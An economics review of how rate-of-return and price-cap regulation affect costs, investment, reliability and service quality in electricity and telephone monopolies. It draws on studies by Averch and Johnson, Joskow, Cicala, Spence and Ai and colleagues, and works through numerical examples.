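# Rate-of-return and price-cap regulation: effects on service quality and safety in regulated monopolies

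## How a regulated monopoly is paid and how its quality is measured

Rate-of-return regulation and price-cap regulation are the two standard ways of controlling what a monopoly may charge. Under rate-of-return regulation, also called cost-of-service regulation, a public regulator sets prices that recover the company's approved costs plus an allowed return on its capital. Under a price cap, the regulator sets a path for prices several years ahead, and the company keeps the gain if its costs are lower than expected and bears the loss if they are higher. The choice affects the size of customers' bills and also determines who pays when the company hires another repair crew or replaces an ageing cable.

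### Why some networks stay monopolies

Brown and Sappington (2023), in *Designing Incentive Regulation in the Electricity Sector*, explain why two electricity networks rarely compete for customers on the same streets. Both would have to recover their building costs to survive, so customers would pay for two sets of wires. Even with one set, transmission, distribution and administration cost American investor-owned utilities about $727 per customer a year between 1994 and 2014. A second network would also be a bad investment, because the first company, having already built its network, would do better to cut prices to operating cost than to close. At those prices, the newcomer would never recover its construction costs.

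Governments therefore tend to leave one network in each area. Without regulation, its owner would charge the most profitable price. Cowan (2002), in *Price-cap regulation*, identifies two harms: money moves from customers to the company, and some people go without a service for which they would have paid the full cost of supply. Brown and Sappington doubt that auctioning the right to run the network every few years can solve the problem without a price regulator, partly because few firms know enough to bid, and partly because an operator that may lose the network at the next auction has less reason to invest in it.

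### Prices that follow costs

A rate-of-return regulator starts from the revenue requirement, the sum the company needs in a year:

**revenue requirement = operating cost + depreciation + (allowed return × rate base)**

Operating cost includes wages and repairs. Depreciation spreads the cost of past investment over the years the equipment is in use. The rate base, which the British call regulatory asset value, is the value of the capital on which the company may earn a return. The allowed return is meant to match what lenders and shareholders could earn elsewhere at similar risk. Dividing the total by expected sales gives the average price. Because only capital earns a return in this formula, the company may favour capital-heavy solutions.

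*Incentive Regulation in Theory and Practice* (Joskow, 2014) gives figures from a review completed in 2004 by Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain. Ofgem assumed that electricity distributors borrowed 57.5% of their capital at 4.1% and raised the rest from shareholders at 7.5%. The weighted average is about 5.5% after inflation, so a rate base of £1,000m would earn £55m a year before any allowance for tax. One distributor, United Utilities, had allowed costs of £212.3m for 2005, including £67.0m for operating costs and £103.5m for capital charges (depreciation and return together). Tax and pensions made up most of the rest.

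United Utilities was under a price cap at the time. Regulators also use the cost-of-service calculation to set the starting price under a price cap.

### Prices that run ahead of costs

The price-cap rule itself is short:

**p₁ = p₀ × (1 + RPI − X)**

Here p₀ is this year's price, p₁ next year's, RPI the rate of retail price inflation and X a percentage the regulator chooses in advance. With inflation at 3% and X at 2%, the price may rise by 1%. The formula does not include the company's own costs.

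Cowan traces the first British use of a price cap to 1982, when a monopoly condom maker was allowed to raise its prices by no more than the increase in a cost index less 1.5%. The rule became famous a year later, when the economist Stephen Littlechild recommended it for British Telecom ahead of privatisation. X was 3, so British Telecom's regulated prices had to fall by 3% a year in real terms. Littlechild saw the cap as a stopgap until competitors arrived.

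No competition is expected in electricity distribution, so the regulator has to renew the cap every few years. Joskow describes how Ofgem did this in 2004. It forecast each company's allowed costs for the next five years, then chose the starting price, p₀, and X so that the present value of revenue equalled the present value of those costs. Many combinations of p₀ and X meet this condition, so the regulator has to use judgement to choose one. Ofgem set X at zero for almost every company and put the adjustment into the starting price, which rose by 1.3% on average. It still expected savings, but had already included them in the cost forecasts.

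### One scale for both

Joskow, following the theorists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, writes both systems as versions of one equation:

**R = a + (1 − b)C**

R is the company's revenue, C its actual cost (including a normal return on capital) and a a fixed sum. The number b is the incentive power, the share of each pound saved or overspent that the company itself keeps or bears. Profit beyond the normal return is R − C, which works out as a − bC, so a pound off costs adds b pounds to profit. Pure cost-of-service regulation has a = 0 and b = 0. A pure price cap has b = 1, with a equal to the regulator's estimate of efficient cost. For a company with expected costs of £100m, the equation gives these results:

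| Incentive power (b) | Fixed sum (a) | Extra profit if costs are £95m | Extra profit if costs are £105m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| 0.4 | £40m | £2m | −£2m |
| 1 | £100m | £5m | −£5m |

Managers work harder to cut costs when they keep more of the savings. In Cowan's model, managers who cut costs by an amount e bear a burden of effort worth φe²/2, where φ determines how quickly that burden grows. They keep a share b of each pound saved, so they cut costs until e = b/φ. (Cowan uses b for the share passed on to customers; the formulas here follow Joskow, who uses it for the share kept.) If effort were the only consideration, b should always be 1, meaning that managers keep all the savings.

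The difficulty is that the regulator does not know what the company's costs could be. It has to set the fixed sum high enough for the company to survive if costs turn out to be unavoidably high, and if they turn out low the company pockets the difference. Cowan works out the best compromise:

**best b = 1 − (1 − α) × φ × (highest possible cost − expected cost)**

The weight α, between 0 and 1, is how much the regulator values a pound of profit compared with a pound for customers. The costs in the brackets are those the company would face before any effort to cut them. A full price cap is best if the regulator knows the company's costs, if it values profit and customers' money equally, or if effort is no burden to managers. Otherwise b should be lower, and the less the regulator knows, the lower it should be. The model treats the service as a fixed product, so it does not account for quality.

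### Regulatory lag and the reset

Regulatory lag makes cost-of-service regulation work more like a price cap. The lag is the gap between a change in a company's costs and the review that resets its prices. During that gap, even a cost-of-service company keeps what it saves, which the economist Alfred Kahn considered an advantage of the system. In 2024, Joskow recalled his earlier finding that about a third of American electric utilities had no formal rate review between 1958 and 1972, and another third had only one. With such long gaps between reviews, these utilities operated under something close to a price cap, though nobody had planned it.

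A price cap sets the time between price reviews in advance. Cowan reports that, at the time of writing, this interval was usually four or five years in Britain and about two in the United States, and he considers the regulator's promise not to interfere between reviews essential. At the review, however, the regulator typically resets prices towards actual costs, and savings pass to customers from then on.

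This weakens the incentive more than the formula suggests. If a company finds a way to save £1 a year for ever right after a five-yearly review, it keeps the first five years of savings, which are worth about 23% of the whole stream when discounted at 5.5%. If it finds the saving a year before the review, its share is about 5%. So a cap with b = 1 on paper has an incentive power of under a quarter for lasting savings, although the company keeps all of a one-off saving. British companies seem to have responded to this incentive. Joskow (2014) reports that they made their greatest cost-cutting efforts early in each period. Ofgem responded in 2004 by undertaking to let companies keep the benefit of a saving for five years, whenever they made it.

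Incentive power can also differ between kinds of spending. Under the 2004 review a distributor in principle bore all of any overspend on operating costs, but only 20% to 40% of an overspend on capital, depending on which option it had picked from a menu. (Ofgem later moved to totex, which treats the two as one total.)

For these reasons, Joskow calls the choice between cost-of-service and incentive regulation "a false dichotomy". His best evidence is a 2022 Massachusetts order for NSTAR, the electricity company serving Boston. Of its 550 pages, a little over 100 deal with the multi-year incentive plan, and the rest apply ordinary cost-of-service principles to set the plan's starting revenue. Real plans may also share profits with customers, pass some uncontrollable costs directly on to them, or include reopeners, which are clauses that allow a change before the next review if stated conditions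 arise. The American "formula rate", which adjusts prices to actual costs every year, is probably the closest to the textbook cost-of-service model. Alabama Power operated under a formula rate, and its critics pointed out in 2013 that it had not faced a formal contested rate hearing in 30 years.

The terms "rate-of-return" and "price-cap" are still useful for describing the two ends of the scale. But to predict what a company will do, we need to know what share of a given cost it bears, and for how long.

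### What quality means

Service quality covers every aspect of a service other than its price, such as steady supply, quick repairs, answered phone calls and safe equipment. Brown and Sappington define the efficient level of quality as the one at which the benefits exceed the costs of delivering it by the most. Spending more on quality than customers would pay for is called gold-plating.

Some aspects of quality are easy to count, such as the complaints, response times, power cuts, energy lost in the wires and staff injuries that American regulators track. Others are much harder to observe, such as the condition of a buried cable or the care taken in an inspection. Littlechild recognised in 1983 that a price cap could tempt British Telecom to let quality slip, but he thought it too difficult to identify every attribute that mattered, so he suggested a general duty in the company's licence.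 A company that puts off maintenance saves money at once, and the damage to service may not show until after the next review.

Power cuts are the best-measured part of quality in electricity. Britain uses two numbers:

- **Customer interruptions (CI)** are the power cuts that customers suffer in a year, per 100 customers connected.
- **Customer minutes lost (CML)** are the minutes without power in a year, averaged over all customers connected.

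A fault that cuts off 20,000 of a network's 1 million customers for 90 minutes adds 2 to CI and 1.8 to CML. The American counterparts are SAIFI (System Average Interruption Frequency Index), which measures interruptions per customer, and SAIDI (System Average Interruption Duration Index), which measures minutes of interruption per customer. Apart from differences in counting rules, a SAIFI of 0.75 equals a CI of 75, and SAIDI equals CML.

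Ofgem's *RIIO-ED2 Regulatory Instructions and Guidance* (2025), part of the rulebook for the price control that runs from April 2023 to March 2028, covers incidents that cut power for three minutes or longer. Timing starts at the first report of lost supply, even if the company usually waits for a second. An incident ends only when the power has stayed on for three hours, or 18 hours if engineers used a temporary supply. Ofgem collects figures on shorter cuts separately, for possible use in a later incentive.

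A good score does not prove good management, because networks differ a good deal in how they are laid out. In Joskow's figures for 2003/04, CI ranged from about 35 in London to about 113 in part of the Midlands.

### Everyday faults and rare disasters

A yearly average can hide the difference between routine outages and those caused by "major events", chiefly big storms. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes SAIDI both with and without major events. According to EIA's *Reliability Metrics Using Any Method of U.S. Distribution System by State*, the average American customer lost power for 611 minutes in 2024 with major events included and 126 minutes without them. SAIFI was 1.52 with major events and 1.04 without. Major events such as Hurricanes Beryl, Helene and Milton accounted for 80% of the time without power, according to EIA's *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours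 without power* (2025).

Counting major events can greatly change SAIDI. South Carolina's rose from 167 minutes in 2023 to 3,137 in 2024, the year of Hurricane Helene. Excluding major events, it fell from 126 to 118. In Puerto Rico, by contrast, EIA puts power cuts in 2025 at 36 hours per customer even without major events.

The line between major events and ordinary outages is partly a convention. Utilities that follow the standard set by IEEE, an engineering body, classify a day as a major event when its SAIDI exceeds a threshold calculated from the previous five years. Other utilities use their own definitions.

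Brown and Sappington use "reliability" to mean ordinary performance and "resiliency" to mean performance in rare, extreme events. The two require different spending, and a network can have good everyday figures for years without anyone learning how it would withstand a hurricane. A price per minute of lost power is a reasonable way to value everyday faults but a poor way to value disasters. Ofgem's "value of lost load", a standard estimate of what a power cut costs customers, is based on what people would pay to avoid fairly short outages. Electricity North West's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long duration supply interruptions* (2025) argues that this estimate misses harms that appear only in longer outages.

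### A tree-cutting example

A hypothetical example shows how everyday quality can be valued in money. A network has 1 million customers, and its owner can spend £2m a year cutting trees back from the lines. This saves each customer 5 minutes of outage a year, so CML falls by 5. Customers value each minute at £0.60, so the saving is worth £3 per customer, or £3m in total. That is more than the £2m cost, so the work is worth doing.

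## Deciding whether prices should follow costs: the evidence on overspending

The standard complaint about rate-of-return regulation is that it makes companies spend too much. This covers two claims, that companies use too much capital for what they produce and that they spend too much on reliability. Economists have tested the first for half a century, with mixed results, but they have much less evidence on the second.

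### The Averch-Johnson effect

The theory comes from Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, who applied it to American telephone and telegraph companies. They imagine a monopoly that chooses its own capital and labour to make as much profit as possible. The regulator limits only its rate of return, so that revenue left after paying for labour may not exceed a fraction s of its capital. The symbols are:

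- K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour.
- r is the yearly cost of £1 of capital, and w is the wage.
- s is the return the regulator allows, which is higher than r.
- R is revenue, which depends on K and L.
- F_K and F_L are the extra output from one more unit of capital or labour.

The company maximises its profit, R − wL − rK, while keeping R − wL no larger than sK. The usual method is to put a price, λ, on the regulator's limit:

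**maximise (R − wL − rK) − λ(R − wL − sK)**

Here λ is the extra profit the company would make if the regulator let it earn £1 more. It lies between 0 and 1 when the limit binds. At the best choice, a little more labour or capital makes no difference to this expression. For labour, that means the extra revenue from one more unit equals w. For capital, it means (1 − λ) times the extra revenue equals r − λs. Dividing the second condition by the first gives the result:

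**F_K/F_L = r/w − [λ/(1 − λ)] × (s − r)/w**

A company that minimised its costs would choose capital and labour so that F_K/F_L = r/w. The regulated company chooses a lower ratio, which means more capital per worker because each extra unit of capital adds less output. Another £1 of capital costs the company r but also raises the profit it may keep, so it behaves as if capital were cheaper than it is.

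Suppose r is 6%, s is 8%, w is 1 and λ is 0.5. The last term is then 2%, and the company treats capital as if it cost 4% a year. If output is the square root of K × L, these are two ways of producing 100 units:

| | Cheapest mix | Regulated company's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | £408m | £500m |
| Labour, per year | £24.5m | £20m |
| True cost, per year | £49m | £50m |
| Allowed profit above the cost of capital | £8.2m | £10m |

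In this example, λ is 0.5 if a 1% price rise cuts the company's sales by 3%. The company holds 22% more capital than it needs, but its costs are only 2% higher because the extra capital replaces some labour.

### What the model does not show

The result is easy to overstate. *The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a university teaching note, points out that a regulated company uses more capital than the cheapest way of producing the same output would require. It does not necessarily use more capital per worker than an unregulated monopoly, which would produce a different amount, nor does it necessarily produce more.

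The problem does not shrink as the allowed return approaches the true cost of capital. In the example, cutting s from 8% to 7% raises the company's capital from £500m to £653m, and it now treats capital as costing 3.5%. The company earns a smaller margin on each pound of capital, so it uses more capital. If s equals r, the company makes no extra profit whatever it does and has no reason to prefer an efficient mix.

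The model also assumes a single uniform product, so it cannot represent differences in quality. Extra capital might be a more efficient boiler, which saves fuel but does nothing to prevent power cuts. According to the teaching note, a company can even gain by buying equipment that produces nothing, because this increases its capital without adding output that it would have to sell at a lower price. Customers would pay for that equipment without getting better service.

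Real regulators behave somewhat differently from the one in the model, which is the main reason Guthrie (2005) leaves it out of *Regulating Infrastructure*, a survey of regulation and investment. Under rate-of-return regulation, the regulator sets prices that should yield a chosen return, but the company's realised return may be higher or lower. A company that wastes money on capital loses profit until the next review, a delay known as regulatory lag.

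### The tests of the 1970s

The first statistical tests of the Averch-Johnson effect used data on American power stations. McKay (1978), in *Two Essays on the Economics of Electricity Supply*, re-examined four of them. Courville, Spann and Petersen had each reported finding the effect, but Boyes had not.

Courville estimated how much electricity each extra dollar of plant or fuel produced at new steam power stations from 1948 to 1966. The ratio between the two did not match the prices of plant and fuel, so he concluded that companies had bought too much plant. McKay objected that a station's total cost reflects both its size and its efficiency. Building a bigger station does not save fuel the way building a more efficient one does, and a utility needs enough capacity to meet peak demand whatever fuel costs. When McKay ran Courville's equation on 29 municipal, federal and Texas plants, the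 estimated contribution of capital was indistinguishable from zero.

Spann estimated λ and found it well above zero. McKay reconstructed the data and got about 0.58, but argued that this did not prove waste. Property and income taxes make capital more expensive for a utility, which can offset the incentive regulation gives it to use more capital. After allowing for taxes, McKay could not reject the hypothesis that Spann's companies had chosen an efficient mix of inputs.

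Petersen compared places with tighter and looser regulation. Costs, and capital's share of them, were higher where a statewide commission regulated utilities. But seven of the nine plants without such a commission were in Texas, and all seven burned only gas. Gas plants are cheaper to build than coal plants, so Petersen may simply have measured the difference between fuels. (Louisiana had both regulation and plentiful gas, and its utilities also overwhelmingly built gas plants.)

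Boyes found no sign that the limit on returns was affecting companies' choices. McKay reached the same conclusion but thought Boyes's study had the same technical faults as Spann's.

In a replacement test, McKay examined whether too much had been spent on thermal efficiency at 39 plants, given the fuel it would save. The spending looked cost-minimising only if capital cost between 16.4% and 18.6% a year, far above the 6% to 8% that other researchers assumed. Taken literally, this means the plants were not efficient enough, the opposite of the predicted bias. But the estimate was imprecise, and using a value at the edge of its margin of error lowered the range to between 7.2% and 8.0%. The test would also miss capital wasted by retiring old plants too early. I do not think it refutes Averch and Johnson, but it shows that the earlier confirmations had established little.

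### Allowed returns and the size of the network

The best recent evidence on capital comes from *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025), which uses four decades of price reviews for American electricity and gas utilities. The paper estimates the return shareholders required, using a standard finance model that relates a share's required return to its risk. Over the past three decades, regulators allowed returns between one and five percentage points higher than that, depending on the assumptions.

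Part of the explanation is that a utility can ask for new prices and a higher return when interest rates rise, but has little reason to ask for a review when they fall. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that reviews were further apart when the existing return favoured the company. Regulatory lag, which Kahn valued because it rewards cost-cutting, therefore also lets a company keep an outdated return. Regulators also seem to use rough rules. They often round the allowed return to a whole number, although a fraction of a percentage point can be worth millions of dollars.

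The two economists measured the effect on investment by comparing successive decisions for the same utility in the same state, allowing for changes common to all utilities in a given month. A return one percentage point further above the benchmark was associated with about 3.4% more capital. Operating expenses did not rise significantly. Among electric utilities, the clearest increase was in local distribution networks, at about 3.1%.

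This supports the common intuition that companies build more when building pays better, but it doesn't quite match the 1962 model, in which a lower allowed return can make the company hold more capital. The causation could also run the other way, because a regulator that wants more investment might grant a higher return to get it. And a utility can enlarge its rate base without adding to the total stock of equipment, by taking over assets that another company already owned.

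The central estimate of the cost to customers was about $7.2 billion a year, with a range of $3.1 billion to $10.6 billion. About $6.2 billion of this came from allowing too high a return on the existing rate base, and only about $1 billion came from the additional capital. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis therefore call the Averch-Johnson distortion largely second-order for customers.

### What happened when power stations left the system

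Several American states ended cost-of-service regulation of power stations in the late 1990s and early 2000s, while others kept it. Cicala (2014), in *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?*, compared stations that stayed regulated with similar stations nearby whose owners had to sell them or move them into unregulated businesses. The price that deregulated stations paid for coal fell by 12% relative to the price regulated stations paid, saving about $1 billion a year, but there was no such difference in gas prices.

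Companies earn no return on fuel, so a bias towards capital cannot by itself explain the coal result. Cicala's explanation is that regulators could see the market price of gas but could not easily tell whether a confidential coal contract was a good deal. A company that could pass its fuel bill to customers had little reason to bargain hard.

Pollution controls fit Averch and Johnson's theory more closely. To meet limits on sulphur, a station could switch to cleaner coal or install a scrubber, which removes sulphur from the exhaust. Scrubbers cost around $400 per kilowatt of capacity, compared with $1,000 to $1,500 for a whole coal station. Cicala found that regulated stations were more likely than deregulated ones to install scrubbers and less likely to switch coal. Meredith Fowlie had reported in 2010 that stations in restructured markets also chose less capital-intensive equipment to control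 nitrogen oxides.

In a comment also titled *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?*, Han, Houde and colleagues (2021) re-estimated the coal-price result with methods that give less weight to extreme cases. The effect fell by more than half and was no longer statistically different from zero. The extreme cases included the plants of a single company, which had renegotiated its coal contracts before discussions about restructuring began. In a reply under the same title, Cicala (2021) accepted that the plants with the most expensive fuel strongly influenced the average, but argued that they should be included because they had expensive long-term contracts and obtained market prices only after deregulation. On this account, coal and gas plants both cut their fuel prices by the amount they had previously paid above their neighbours' prices.

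So the 12% is a poor guide to what an ordinary plant would save. It may still be informative about the worst buyers, whom a regulator most needs to find. The dispute was about fuel prices, not the scrubber result.

The companies that gave up their power stations kept their wires, which stayed under cost-of-service regulation. Cicala (2022), in *Restructuring the Rate Base*, studied 123 utilities, of which 44 had divested some or all of their stations, and compared these with similar-sized utilities within 500 miles. Nine years after the change, the average divesting utility had $0.45 billion more in transmission and distribution capital than expected, an increase of 9.5%, almost all of it in distribution. The 2025 version has the same figures.

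Cicala suggests that regulators watch the prices customers pay more closely than the utility's costs. When generation became cheaper, a utility could add to its rate base without raising the total price, so shareholders could earn what customers would otherwise have saved. The comparison includes only 44 divesting utilities, which makes it less reliable than one between individual power stations. Cicala also cannot tell whether the money bought improvements that customers valued or equipment that was left in warehouses.

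### Was reliability gold-plated?

Neither of these studies of network capital measured power cuts. Showing that reliability itself was excessive requires comparing the cost of the last improvement with its value to customers.

The classic case is generating reserves, the capacity a power system needs above its highest demand to cover maintenance and breakdowns. McKay describes the rules that American utilities had used to size these reserves, such as 15% of peak demand or the combined size of the two largest generating units. Engineers later calculated the probability of having to cut customers off and kept it below a chosen limit. Regulators discussed the limit but did not set it. It seems to have rested on an informal understanding that customers were not complaining much.

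A simple calculation can test such a limit. A traditional American standard allows a shortage on one day in ten years, or 2.4 hours a year if the day is taken as 24 hours. Suppose the last kilowatt of reserve costs $60 a year and is needed only in those hours. It supplies 2.4 kilowatt-hours a year, at $25 each. The reserve is too large if customers would pay less than $25 to avoid losing a kilowatt-hour, and too small if they would pay more. In 1975, Michael Telson used a comparison of this kind to argue that the usual standard called for too much reserve. The answer depends heavily on the value placed on lost power, which is hard to measure.

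Even if the standard was too strict, the Averch-Johnson effect was not necessarily to blame. McKay points out that reserve capacity does not replace fuel, so an excess of it is gold-plating and not the substitution that the model describes. An engineering rule can also bind a utility under any form of price control. But cost-of-service regulation weakens the utility's reasons to object, because customers pay for the reserve and shareholders earn a return on it. It may also weaken the utility's reasons to reduce peak demand. The teaching note treats the rarity of higher peak-time prices in the United States as a sign of capital bias, since such prices would have reduced the need for new plant.

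Australia's network spending is just as hard to attribute to one cause. It rose sharply in the late 2000s, especially in New South Wales and Queensland, where state governments had tightened reliability standards after blackouts. The networks were under multi-year incentive regulation rather than a pure cost-of-service system, and their allowed returns were generous. Some of the money probably bought reliability that customers would not have chosen, but the standards required much of the work and the returns made it attractive. The case therefore does not prove, as some critics claim, that cost-of-service regulation leads to gold-plating.

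### Why companies may invest too little

The Averch-Johnson model assumes that the company will receive the allowed return for as long as its equipment lasts. In practice, the company has to trust future regulators to keep allowing that return. A cable may last 40 years and has little value anywhere else. Once it is in the ground, a regulator can please customers by cutting the return, and the company cannot undo the investment. A company that expects this will invest less, even if customers would gladly pay for the cable. Economists call this a commitment problem.

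Lim and Yurukoglu (2018) estimated a model of American electricity distribution in which utilities choose investment while anticipating how regulators will treat them later. They found that utilities invest too little in equipment that reduces power cuts, and would invest more if regulators could commit to future returns. Politically conservative states allowed higher returns, which eased the problem, but their utilities also lost more electricity on the way to customers, a sign of weaker pressure on managers. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis cite this work as a reason not to infer from high returns that networks are too large overall. A high return may partly compensate for the risk that a later regulator will allow a lower one.

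Nuclear power shows that the risk is real. Guthrie reports that regulators refused to let utilities recover about $19 billion of the cost of nuclear plants, and that utilities then cancelled many planned plants. The plants begun in the 1970s, to which the refusals applied, had run far over budget, and demand had grown more slowly than forecast, so some cancellations would have made sense anyway. Still, the refusals moved a risk from customers to shareholders. Regulators also continue to refuse recovery. In 2023, Georgia's regulator disallowed $3.3 billion of the cost of two new reactors at the Vogtle plant, according to Joskow and Schmalensee (2024) in *Cost of Service Regulation of Electricity Distribution Services in the U.S.*

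Under the Supreme Court's 1944 *Hope* decision, American regulators must set prices that give a company a reasonable opportunity to recover efficiently incurred costs and earn a fair return. This protects investors from outright confiscation, but it doesn't settle which costs were efficient or what return is fair.

### Cutting trees or buying wires

Knowledge Problem's *Regulation and Utility Performance* (2024) applies the capital argument to Houston, where Hurricane Beryl caused 2.7 million power cuts. A utility recovers the cost of trimming trees but earns no profit on it. If it replaces wooden poles with metal ones, the new poles enter the rate base and earn a return. This incentive alone does not show that Houston's utility trimmed too little.

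The tree-cutting example from the previous section can put numbers on the choice. The network could spend £2m a year on trees and save its customers 5 minutes of outage each, worth £3m in total. Suppose it could get the same 5 minutes by spending £30m on insulated wires that last 30 years. Capital costs 6% a year, the regulator allows 8%, and both options are measured over 30 years in today's money:

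| | Cutting trees | Insulated wires |
|---|---|---|
| Value to customers | £41.3m | £41.3m |
| Real cost | £27.5m | £30.0m |
| Customers pay | £27.5m | £35.4m |
| Profit above the cost of capital | £0 | £5.4m |

Shareholders prefer the wires, which cost £2.5m more for the same reliability. Choosing them costs customers £7.9m, mostly because customers pay an excessive return and partly because the work itself costs more. In Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's national figures, the excessive return accounts for an even larger share of the cost. Customers still value the reliability at more than they pay for it, so it is not gold-plated here.

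If the company expects future regulators to allow only 5%, it loses £2.7m on the wires and will avoid them even on a street where trimming does not work. A company can therefore invest too much capital or too little, depending on the return it expects regulators to allow. Totex is meant to remove any preference between capital and operating spending. The same preference matters on a much larger scale in California, where utilities can bury power lines instead of trimming around them.

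## Predicting what a fixed price does to quality: theory and the American telephone companies

Under cost-of-service regulation, the company in the tree-cutting example preferred insulated wires because they earned a return and trimming did not. Under a price cap, it has a simpler reason to neglect its trees, because until the next review it keeps whatever money it does not spend on them. Its customers suffer more power cuts, but they pay the same price and cannot switch to another network.

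### Who gains from better service

The economist Michael Spence analysed this problem in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975). Suppose a company charges a capped price p, and one more unit costs it c to supply. If it improves its service it cannot raise the price, so it gains only when customers buy more:

**company's gain = (p − c) × extra sales**

Customers also gain on every unit they already buy. If the improvement makes each of those units worth v more to them on average, the total gain is roughly:

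**total gain = (p − c) × extra sales + v × existing sales**

The company pays the whole cost of the improvement but receives nothing from the last term, so it turns down work worth doing. The gap is widest when customers are captive, because they buy nearly the same amount however poor the service is.

An unregulated monopoly can raise its price when it improves its product, but only by what the improvement is worth to its least committed customers, who would otherwise stop buying. Prices therefore don't show how much the other customers value quality. A regulator needs to know the average value across all customers, and Spence regarded finding it as the central difficulty.

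In the tree-cutting example, trimming costs £2m a year and saves each of 1 million customers 5 minutes without power, worth £3m in total. Suppose the average customer uses 4,000 kilowatt-hours a year and the network earns 5p on each. With five more minutes of supply, it would sell about 38,000 more kilowatt-hours and earn an extra £1,900.

| Situation | Company's yearly gain from trimming | Does it spend the £2m? |
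|---|---|---|
| No regulation; the least committed customers would pay £3 more | £3m | Yes |
| No regulation; the least committed customers would pay £1 more | £1m | No |
| Price cap, captive customers | £1,900 | No |
| Price cap; trimming also avoids £2.1m of repairs | £2.1m | Yes |
| Price cap; trimming keeps 25,000 customers who would otherwise switch, each worth £100 a year | £2.5m | Yes |

Even £1,900 is probably too high, because people run the washing machine later if the power fails. If the regulator caps revenue instead of price, the company gains nothing from extra sales.

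A less strict cap would produce the same result. With an incentive power of 0.4, the company would still bear £0.8m of the cost, hundreds of times what it would gain. Regulatory lag gives a cost-of-service company the same motive between reviews, but a company under a price cap is guaranteed to keep the profit from neglect for a known number of years.

Spence suggested that rate-of-return regulation may have attractive features when quality can vary. If better service requires capital, the bias toward capital that Averch and Johnson described encourages the company to provide it. The bias doesn't encourage spending on repair crews, because their wages earn no return.

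### When a capped company still improves its service

The last two rows of the table show how the prediction can fail. When a customer switches to a competitor, the company loses the whole margin, not just five minutes of it. Some improvements also pay for themselves, as when a new cable needs fewer repairs than the old one. High margins on added sales weaken the prediction too. Once a telephone company has built its network, an extra long-distance call or an optional service such as call waiting costs it very little to provide, so it loses almost the full price of each one it fails to sell.

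Economists disagreed about whether capping prices would raise or lower quality. Noam, in *The Quality of Regulation in Regulating Quality* (1991), surveyed the theory as the first American states were trying price caps. Some models predicted that a price cap would improve quality. An unregulated monopoly may keep its basic service poor so that customers who care about quality will pay a large premium for something better. If the regulator caps the price of the better service, the company has less reason to keep the basic service poor. Other models predicted that quality would fall. Nearly all of them treated quality as a single quantity, so Noam thought they were of limited use to regulators.

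### Comparing states that switched with states that did not

American telephone companies provide a good test, because regulators switched them to price caps at different times. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national regulator, capped AT&T's long-distance prices in 1989. In 1991 it capped what the large local companies charged long-distance companies for access to their networks. State commissions controlled most other local prices. The number of states with price caps rose from 4 in 1990 to 10 in 1994, 22 in 1995 and 37 in 1999 (Abel 2000, *The Performance of the State Telecommunications Industry Under Price-Cap Regulation*).

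Most of the research uses figures that the companies themselves filed with the FCC, usually one set per company per state. As the FCC's *Quality of Service* explains, they cover:

- how long customers waited for a new line, and how often the company met the date it had promised;
- trouble reports, which are customers' reports of faults, and the time taken to repair them;
- failures of the switches that connect calls;
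- complaints to regulators, and surveys of customer satisfaction.

The FCC set no quality standards of its own. It expanded the reporting programme in 1991 because of the new price caps, and only companies under the federal cap had to file. The large local companies filed for every state they served, including states that still used rate-of-return regulation, so researchers could compare the two systems. But every company in the data already had a federal cap on part of its business, so the comparison measures the effect of adding a state cap rather than of moving a whole company from rate-of-return regulation to price caps.

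For example, suppose average repair time rises from 20 to 26 hours in a state that adopts a price cap, and from 20 to 23 hours in a state that does not. Something common to both states probably explains three of the six extra hours. The other three are the estimated effect of the cap, if repair times would otherwise have risen equally in both states.

### Faster installation, slower repairs

The earliest comparison, by Timothy Tardiff and William Taylor in 1993, combined several measures of service quality into one index for 1990. Service was no worse in states with incentive regulation, a category that includes price caps and plans for sharing profits with customers. But only four states had price caps in 1990, and Abel points out that an overall index can hide a decline in one measure if another improves.

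In 1998, Chunrong Ai and David Sappington examined aspects of service quality separately. In Abel's account of their results for 1992 to 1996, household repairs took five hours longer in price-cap states than in rate-of-return states, but complaints per line were 29.9% lower among households and 44.3% lower among businesses. The repair result was based on only two years of data.

Complaints are a weak measure of service quality, because they depend partly on whether customers know where to complain. In the FCC's figures for 2008, Verizon's southern companies took about twice as long to complete household repairs as Ameritech, the local company in five Midwestern states, but received 37 times as many complaints per line.

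The fullest study is by Ai, Martinez and Sappington (2004), in *Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality*, who covered 1991 to 2002. They again found improvement on some measures and decline on others. The last column of this table gives a likely reason for each, based on Spence's condition:

| Measure | Under incentive regulation | What the company gains by doing better |
|---|---|---|
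| Time to install a new line | Shorter | Revenue starts sooner |
| Trouble reports | Fewer | Fewer repair visits |
| Customer satisfaction | Higher | Better prospects of keeping the plan |
| Promised installation dates met | Fewer | Little, if the customer waits anyway |
| Time to resolve reported problems | Longer | Little, if the monthly charge continues |

The pattern fits the theory, but the explanation was devised after the results were known, and the revenue from installing a line a day sooner is small. Technology may matter more, because new switches reduced faults and let companies turn on some lines without sending a technician, while repairs and appointments still required one. Trevor Roycroft and Martha Garcia-Murillo, who studied trouble reports in 2000, considered technology and competition as well as regulation.

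A similar split had appeared before most states adopted price caps. Nationally, Noam reports that the share of reporting units that met their targets for transmission quality rose from 90% to 94.3% between 1985 and 1988, while the share of household orders completed on time fell from 98% to about 97%. In New York, the share of home service calls that were missed rose from 10% to 15% after the breakup of the national Bell system in 1984, although it later improved somewhat. Someone who simply compares the 1980s with the 1990s could easily attribute to price caps a change that was already under way.

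### How competition changed the result

Ai and colleagues, in the *Technical Appendix* to their paper, explain how they estimated the effects. Their equation for each measure allows for lasting differences between states and for changes common to all states in a given year. It also includes mergers, the age of the network and the amount of local competition. For measures such as hours and days, the estimated effect of a price cap at the average level of competition is:

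**effect = α + 0.1918 × γ**

Here α is the effect without local competition, γ is how much the effect changes as competition increases, and 0.1918 is the average of the competition measure.

The appendix gives simpler estimates that do not correct for how states chose their regulation. For household installations, α is −1.345 and γ is 2.830, so a price cap shortens the wait by about 0.8 business days. For household repairs, α is −0.378 and γ is 12.62, so repairs take about two hours longer under a price cap.

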